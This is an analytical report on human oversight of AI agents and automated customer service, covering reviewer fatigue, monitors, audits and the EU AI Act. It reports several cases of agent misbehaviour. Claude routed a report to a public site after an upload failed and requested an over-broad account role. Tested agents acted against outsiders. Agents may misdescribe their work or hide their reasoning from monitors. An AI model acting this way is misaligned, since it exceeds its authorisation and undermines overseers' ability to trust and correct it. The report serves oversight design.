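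Lower turnover alone could hardly justify the expense. Replacing a skilled employee can cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 per replacement, the centre would have to prevent about 14 of its roughly 24 annual departures to recover $288,000. A short break would take as much staff time and might provide a better rest, although it would teach nothing.

Giving staff some ordinary calls can also help the centre check the software. If it chooses these calls at random from those the software would have handled, it can compare the results of staff and software on the same type of case. A smaller random share may therefore be worthwhile even if it turns out to have little effect on skill.

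**Unaided practice.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, giving them a simulator. A call centre can use its closed cases as a cheap substitute. An employee reads the customer's first message and the account record, decides what to do, and then sees what happened. The employee gets the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential, without keeping any customers waiting.

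Practice on old cases prepares staff best for problems that have happened before. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A call centre might train staff by asking them to find out why a payment failed when the written procedure doesn't cover the cause.

Singh and colleagues list other ways to preserve independent judgement, including a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access to AI. Workers can also commit to an answer before they see the software's. The oil company Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI. Answering first suits staff who approve refunds drafted by software, because they have to think about the case instead of just agreeing. It also slows every approval, so a company might require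 it for only one case in ten.

**Training with AI data** is the remedy with the strongest evidence. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (2025), Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues studied the call centre of a large European financial company. Staff there already met individually with a trainer every other week on average. Trainers used to prepare by choosing three recent calls, which were often unrepresentative. In 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began receiving an AI analysis of every call, including its topic, the time on hold and the employee's way of speaking.

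Calls became about 10% shorter, and customer satisfaction rose slightly. Newer staff shortened their calls by 17%, and longer-serving staff by 7%. Newer staff put customers on hold less while they looked for help, which suggests they knew more of the answers. Longer-serving staff mainly spoke more concisely. Trainers showed staff parts of the AI's analysis, but staff had no direct access to it. The tool did not help them during calls, so they would have kept what they learned even if the software had broken down.

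The study covers less than a year and only two teams that received the new training, so something else in those teams could have affected the result. The most experienced staff did not attend these sessions, so it is unclear whether the method would help them keep their skills. A company without individual training can't assume a 10% improvement, because the study measured the benefit of adding AI data to sessions that already existed. Shorter calls are only indirect evidence of skill, so a centre should also check whether customers come back with the same problem.

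The most reasonable plan for the invented centre is to give newcomers ordinary calls, have staff practise regularly on closed cases, and provide better data to any trainers it already employs. It should give ordinary calls to everyone only after a test has shown that experienced staff are losing skills that matter.

None of these remedies would be enough if the centre's software broke down completely. About 333 hours of calls would arrive in a day, and the 60 remaining staff, however skilled, would have time for only 200 hours, or 60% of the work. The centre needs to decide in advance which callers can wait, and to have a way of ringing them back.

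### Mixed or specialised supervisors

A company that has people watch its automated agent must also decide whether to make supervision a separate job. In a specialised arrangement, some staff only supervise the software and others only answer customers, while in a mixed arrangement everyone does both.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* argues that specialists might notice an angry customer earlier and step in more willingly. But they would no longer handle ordinary service from start to finish, so they could lose touch with customers' problems and become less skilled. Spending their days with people the software had already frustrated could also exhaust them. Mixed roles keep staff in practice but may delay a takeover when the supervisor is busy with someone else.

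The paper presents these as arguments, and Alibaba's trial can't settle them because it tested only the mixed role. The one measured advantage of that role was a small improvement in customers' ratings of the chats left to staff. The weak results after emotional escalations may be a disadvantage, although specialists might have done no better with the same late alerts.

The choice should depend partly on how reliable the software is. Alibaba's supervisors took over 65% of the automated agent's chats, so a specialist there would have had plenty to do. If a better automated agent needed help in only 2% of chats, someone who watched 20 chats an hour would step in about once every two and a half hours. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something that rarely changes. An automatic alarm would have to do most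 of the monitoring, and the specialist would get no interesting work and little practice.

Mixed roles are therefore the better default for reliable software, as long as a supervisor can leave other customers for a moment when an alarm sounds. Specialists make more sense when takeovers are frequent and a delay of a few minutes would do serious harm, as in chats about fraud.

A company could also rotate the job. If each of the 60 employees supervised for one day a week and answered customers on the other four, 12 people would be supervising at any time without other chats to distract them. Nobody would spend the whole week with frustrated customers or go more than a few days without handling a case from beginning to end. But the company would have to train 60 supervisors instead of 12, and each would have only a fifth of a specialist's experience in the role.

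## Setting escalation rules for AI agents that act on their own

A refund agent with three tools can do only limited damage, but other AI agents have far more freedom. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files, runs commands on its user's computer and can change live systems. It may work for long stretches without anyone watching, and its mistakes can affect people who don't know it exists. Someone still has to decide which of its actions a person should check.

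### How current agents involve people

People take part in an agent's work in four main ways. The agent can ask for permission before an action and wait for the user to approve it. It can ask a question, such as which of two designs the user prefers. The user can interrupt the agent while it works. Someone can also review the result later, as when a programmer reads a proposed change before adding it to a product.

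Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without asking, but they also interrupted it more.

| | Newer users | After about 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without requesting permission | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

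A turn is the work the agent does until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong, much like an employee watching several chats. But people who are still using a tool after 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Interruptions are also a poor measure of supervision. Users supplied missing information or a correction in 32% of them. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

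Interrupting an agent works only if someone is paying attention. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the minimum length of the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

An agent can stop to ask questions without anyone watching it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were for missing passwords or access, and 11% were to request approval. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask needless questions or fail to stop when it should.

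Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of these actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). This is the opposite of what the cost rule implies if complex tasks carry more risk, although approving every step also takes longer when a task has more steps. The figures are rough because Claude judged each action in isolation and could not see any later review.

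### How well permission requests work

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove they are careless, because a careful user should also approve nearly all requests if only one in a thousand is dangerous. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may reject a safe plan because they want something different.

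To test whether users pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. Anthropic then tested auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, on the same commands. The published totals show how the testers' decisions overlapped with the classifier's, though the overlap has to be calculated.

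| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only six (5%) of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that people were good at catching what auto mode missed.

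Attention also declined with repetition. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. Ordinary users can easily reach 50 requests, since they use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

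The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing to lose, so someone protecting a company's customer database would probably look harder. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and users who face fewer interruptions get more work out of it. Anthropic's article does not give the share of safe commands that auto mode blocked in the experiment, so the 89% shows only half of the classifier's performance, since software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

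Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who prefer to approve each step may be working on riskier systems.

### A reviewer and 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor flags 100 actions, including 16 of the harmful ones, and holds them until a reviewer decides. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions held. After months of mostly false alarms, the same reviewer becomes careless and catches 60%.

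| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the monitor misses | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful actions the reviewer approves | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Share of all harmful actions stopped | 72% | 48% |

When the reviewer becomes careless, 4.8 more harmful actions get through each day, which is more than the monitor misses. Even a monitor that flagged all 20 harmful actions would not make up for this, because the careless reviewer would stop only 12. Yet the company's ordinary records would show 100 flags and 100 completed reviews a day whether the reviewer was careful or careless.

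At five minutes and $3 a review, the 100 reviews cost $300, or about $21 for each harmful action a careful reviewer stops. Reviewing the other 1,900 actions would cost $5,700 and stop at most 3.6 more harmful actions, or about $1,580 each. The extra reviews are worthwhile if a harmful action deletes a customer's records, but not if it misspells a file name.

### Acting before damage builds up

Evidence from call centres suggests that late takeovers go badly, though no experiment has isolated the effect of timing. The argument for handing over early is stronger when an agent changes other systems, because a person who takes over late may have to undo the agent's work as well as finish it.

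The earliest useful time for a person to review an agent's work is when the agent presents its plan. One decision about a plan can replace dozens about single commands, and the person makes it before anything has happened. But a plan doesn't show what the agent will do when a step fails. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A person who had read the plan would have seen only the upload to the company drive.

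A company therefore needs a second check during the work. The check should include earlier actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. Copying a customer list to a temporary folder and uploading a folder are both ordinary actions, but doing one after the other may leak the list.

An agent could also hand over to a person after repeated trouble. Claude Code returns to asking the user for permission if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. This resembles the limit on failed attempts in a chatbot. However, the user may have been working for hours by then, and testers caught very little late in a session. A run of blocked actions might make people more alert than a routine request does, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

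### Matching flags to reviewers' capacity

Reviewing 100 flags at five minutes each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, slightly more than one person's working day. Suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, so that it flags 200 actions, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. If the reviewer has to rush and catches only 60% of those 18, they stop 10.8 harmful actions, fewer than the 14.4 they would have stopped with 100 flags.

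The lesson from call centres applies here too, except that a company can control how much work it gives its AI agents, whereas a call centre can't control how many customers ring. If reviewers fall behind, the company can run fewer agents or hold back the riskier tasks until the queue clears, though it will be tempted to let the waiting actions go ahead without review.

Another way to reduce the number of flags is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can work without affecting anything outside. Most actions inside it need no approval, because the worst result is a ruined copy. But according to Anthropic, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs network access weakens the isolation.

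### Auditing what nobody reviewed

The invented company's monitor misses 4 harmful actions among the 1,900 it doesn't flag each day, a rate of about 0.2%. If an audit of 300 unflagged actions found no harmful ones, it would support an upper limit of 1%, which would allow 19 missed harmful actions a day. The audit has about an even chance of finding none of the four, so reviewers would learn little from a clean result.

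A larger sample helps but is expensive. Auditors who read 300 actions a day for ten days would probably find about six harmful ones, enough to show that the monitor has a gap. This would take 250 hours, or $9,000 at the same hourly cost. The company could get more from those hours by sampling some kinds of action more heavily, such as those the monitor scored just below its threshold, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate of harmful actions.

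The company can also test the monitor by planting harmful actions for it to catch. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the attacks that had succeeded, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the old attacks and a new set that Anthropic had never seen. Such tests need far fewer cases than a random audit because every case is harmful. They can't measure how often real agents do harm, and Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate in normal use. The company also needs the random audit to find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to insert.

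### Treating irreversible actions differently

Insurers let software pay small claims but not refuse them, because a wrong refusal can do much more harm. For agents, the corresponding distinction is usually between actions the company can undo and actions it can't. If 0.8% of the invented company's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, that is only 16 a day. A reviewer could check each one before it happens and still have most of the day for other flags.

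The company can also make some actions reversible. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after a month. This gives a reviewer time to step in without making the agent wait. Some actions can't be reversed, such as posting a password on a public website.

An agent can review its own decisions instead of handing them to a person. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested a customer service agent that does this before it changes a company's records. Following a short instruction, the model first labels each conversation simple or complex. A conversation is complex if, for example, the customer wants an exchange but would accept a refund if the item is out of stock. Conversations labelled complex stay on a stricter path, which Chen and colleagues call "escalated" although no person is involved. On this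 path, before each refund, cancellation or other change, the same model has to consider whether it has the right order, whether the change covers too much, and whether the change would block something else the customer wants.

The evaluation used 114 simulated retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. An agent passed a task if it got the right result in at least three of four attempts. In 61 of the tasks, the ordinary agent's conversations had shown conflicts between the customer's wishes, the records and the policy. Subtracting the results for these 61 from the totals gives the results for the other 53.

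| Model playing the customer, and model used for the agent | Tasks with a conflict (61) | Other tasks (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.5 | 37 rose to 45 | 30 fell to 29 |
| Gemini 2.5, ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 rose to 53 | 48 fell to 36 |
| Gemini 3.5, Gemini 3.5 | 41 rose to 45 | 48 stayed the same |

The agent did better on the tasks with conflicts in all three combinations, but the fall from 48 to 36 is larger than any of the gains. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks dilute the benefit in the overall figures, but dilution would only shrink a gain, and here the total fell. They also report that only tasks with conflicts reached the stricter path. If that was true of the ChatGPT agent too, something else must have changed its results on the routine tasks by 12, and it could also have produced some of the gains.

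In the first combination, only 29 of the 244 attempts at tasks with conflicts reached the stricter path. Most of those conversations looked routine at first and became complicated later, for example when the agent found that an item was out of stock. This is further evidence that a company can't choose every case for review at the start.

An agent that checks its own work may repeat its original mistake, because the same model does the work and the check. But the check takes little enough computation to run before every irreversible action, and a person could then review only the actions that matter most or that the model still rates as uncertain.

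Benchmarks like τ²-bench are a poor guide to when an agent should hand over a case. To pass a τ²-bench task, an agent must leave the correct final records and give the customer the right information. An agent that passes a difficult refund to a person leaves the records unchanged, so it fails the task just as it would if it had refunded the wrong order. Some airline tasks include requests that the agent should probably refuse or escalate, such as a cancellation the rules forbid. But a useful test of escalation would penalise each handover and penalise each harmful change more heavily. *Act or Escalate?* did this for simple yes-or-no predictions. An agent that handed over every hard task would then score higher than one that guessed, but lower than one that knew which hard tasks it could do.

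### Keeping reviewers practised

Skill loss is a greater danger for people who review an agent's actions than for call-centre staff, because reviewers may do little except approve. In the invented company, 16 of the 100 flagged actions are harmful, which gives the reviewer regular practice. If better agents cut the harmful share of the 2,000 actions by nine-tenths, the reviewer would see only about three harmful actions among 200 flags every two days.

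The company could add harmless test actions to the reviewer's work, as an insurer can add old claims to its doctors' work. It could do this safely by changing only the text that the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's experiment. Five tests a day would give 100 results in 20 working days, easily enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 60%. The reviewer would also learn of each miss straight away, whereas a real harmful action might not come to light for months.

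Reviewers need practice at doing the work as well as judging it. Someone who hasn't repaired a database in two years may correctly stop an agent from deleting one, but not know how to finish the repair. A company could have its reviewers do a few tasks a month without the agent.

### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Practice doesn't give a reviewer a reason to pay attention. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep people checking AI's work rises sharply as the AI improves, because checking takes effort even when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton summarises their argument in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

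*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the problem a simple mathematical form. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a person who makes an effort catches the error with probability q. A person who makes no effort submits the AI's answer. The final answer is wrong with probability p(1 − q) if the person makes an effort and p if they don't, so effort raises the chance of a correct answer by only p × q.

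Now suppose the company pays a bonus w for each correct result, and checking costs the reviewer effort worth c. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

w × p × q > c.

With effort worth 50 cents and a 90% chance of catching an error, the required bonus is as follows.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Bonus needed for each correct result |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5.56 |
| 1% | $55.56 |
| 0.1% | $555.56 |

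Because the AI is nearly always right, the reviewer would also collect this bonus for nearly every action without checking anything. No company would pay $555 per action on those terms. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational company might delay adopting better AI, rely on it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua offers some support for the last option. In an account relayed by Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those with a poorer AI stayed more alert and improved over time.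 Choosing a worse system is still a strange solution, because reviewers have to catch all the extra errors before the company gains anything.

Test actions avoid much of the problem, because the company knows the right answer to each one and doesn't have to pay for the AI's successes. If 5% of the actions in the queue are tests, a bonus of about $11 for each one caught is enough to justify 50 cents of effort on every action (0.05 × 0.9 × $11.11 = $0.50). The bonus doesn't have to rise as real errors become rarer. The company would also need to deduct something for false alarms, or a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

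Even with perfect incentives, stopping a harmful action costs more as such actions become rarer. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer's effort costs about $56 per error caught, and at 0.1% about $556. At some point the money would be better spent elsewhere, for example on a better monitor. Knowledge at Wharton reports that companies do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. A reviewer who checks only database changes, where most of the errors occur, can stay attentive at a much lower cost.

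### Where the comparison with customer service fails

When an agent acts on its own, there may be no customer to complain about its mistakes. If a coding agent weakens a security setting, nobody may notice until someone exploits it. The people an agent harms may also have no connection with the company that runs it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an incident in which agents the institute was testing took sustained action against real people outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. A company whose agents can reach outsiders can't rely on a measure like the repeat-contact rate to find mistakes, so it has to inspect the systems its agents have changed and give outsiders a way to report problems.

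Errors can also repeat across many copies of an agent. Suppose a team of staff and a group of identical agents each handle 2,000 cases a day and average 20 errors a day. The staff make roughly 20 every day, while the agents might make none for 99 days and 2,000 on the next, after a supplier renames a field in its database. An audit of the agents on almost any day would find no errors, and on the bad day the review queue would be useless. The company needs a rule that pauses every copy when the same kind of problem appears several times in a short period. Releasing changes to 1% of cases first, as Nubank does, helps with the company's own changes but not with a supplier's. Copies do have an advantage over staff, because a correction can reach all of them at once.

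Losses also don't always have a ceiling. The cost rule works well when a manager can say what an error costs, as when an insurer limits its software to $500 a claim. But suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. Its expected cost is $100, so a $3 review would be well worth the money. However, the company would have to observe about 300,000 such actions without a disaster before it could be 95% confident that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000. For losses this large, it should remove the software's ability to cause them instead of estimating a risk and setting a threshold. Anthropic has done something similar with what it calls hard denies. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

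An agent may know more than its reviewer, whereas in a call centre the person who receives a case can usually work out the right answer, given time. If a reviewer misjudges 10% of complicated code changes and the agent gets only 4% wrong, asking the reviewer whether the code is correct will add errors. As agents improve, fewer of their technical decisions will be worth sending to a person.

The reviewer still knows things that the agent doesn't, such as what the company wants and what it has authorised. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. A reviewer who couldn't have set up either kind of access could see that the role allowed far more than the request. A company should therefore ask reviewers questions they can answer, such as whether an action goes beyond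 the request. Automatic tests and other software can check whether the code is correct.

Finally, the agent's own account of its work may be unreliable. In customer service, the main danger is a summary that passes on an honest misunderstanding. An agent doing something its user would not want might also describe it misleadingly, or leave no visible reasoning for a monitor to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December report, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Reviewers should be able to see the agent's explanation alongside records it can't edit, such as a log of every command and the resulting changes.

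### Article 14 and the case against relying on people

The European Union's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm each identification before anyone acts on it.

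"High-risk" covers listed uses and certain regulated products. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so a European version of Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall under Article 14. A shop's refund agent or an ordinary coding agent normally would not, even if it can do expensive damage.

The obligations are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

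| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as decisions about public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. By October 2026 the EU had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Companies therefore have about a year to prepare, with no agreed test of whether their oversight is effective.

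The main objection to Article 14 is that people may be unable to provide the oversight it calls for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "Oversight degrades the overseer", because watching an agent weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators, but an agent can also produce more complicated output than anyone can read.

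Article 14 addresses part of the danger by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness is a weak remedy. The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated and had a button to refuse the command, yet 86% approved it. A company could satisfy a narrow reading of the law with a trained reviewer and a stop button, and still get no more protection than a patient gets from a doctor who signs refusals in batches.

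An overseer can also make things worse by making everyone else less careful. Engineers may accept a weaker monitor because a person will check its flags, and managers may blame the reviewer for an error that nobody in that position could have caught. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the complaint that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

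These objections are strong against a system whose only safeguard is a person, but Article 14 doesn't require such a system. It allows technical measures inside the system as well as human ones, and it applies alongside other requirements for high-risk AI. Human review can also still help. The careless reviewer in the invented company stops 9.6 harmful actions a day, and a person can judge whether an action was authorised even when software is better at judging whether it will work.

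*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends designing agents around the limits of human attention and measuring how well oversight works in practice. Because Article 14 uses the word "effectively", the missing standards could require this. For example, they could require companies to report how many test actions their reviewers catch at the start of a shift and again after several hours.
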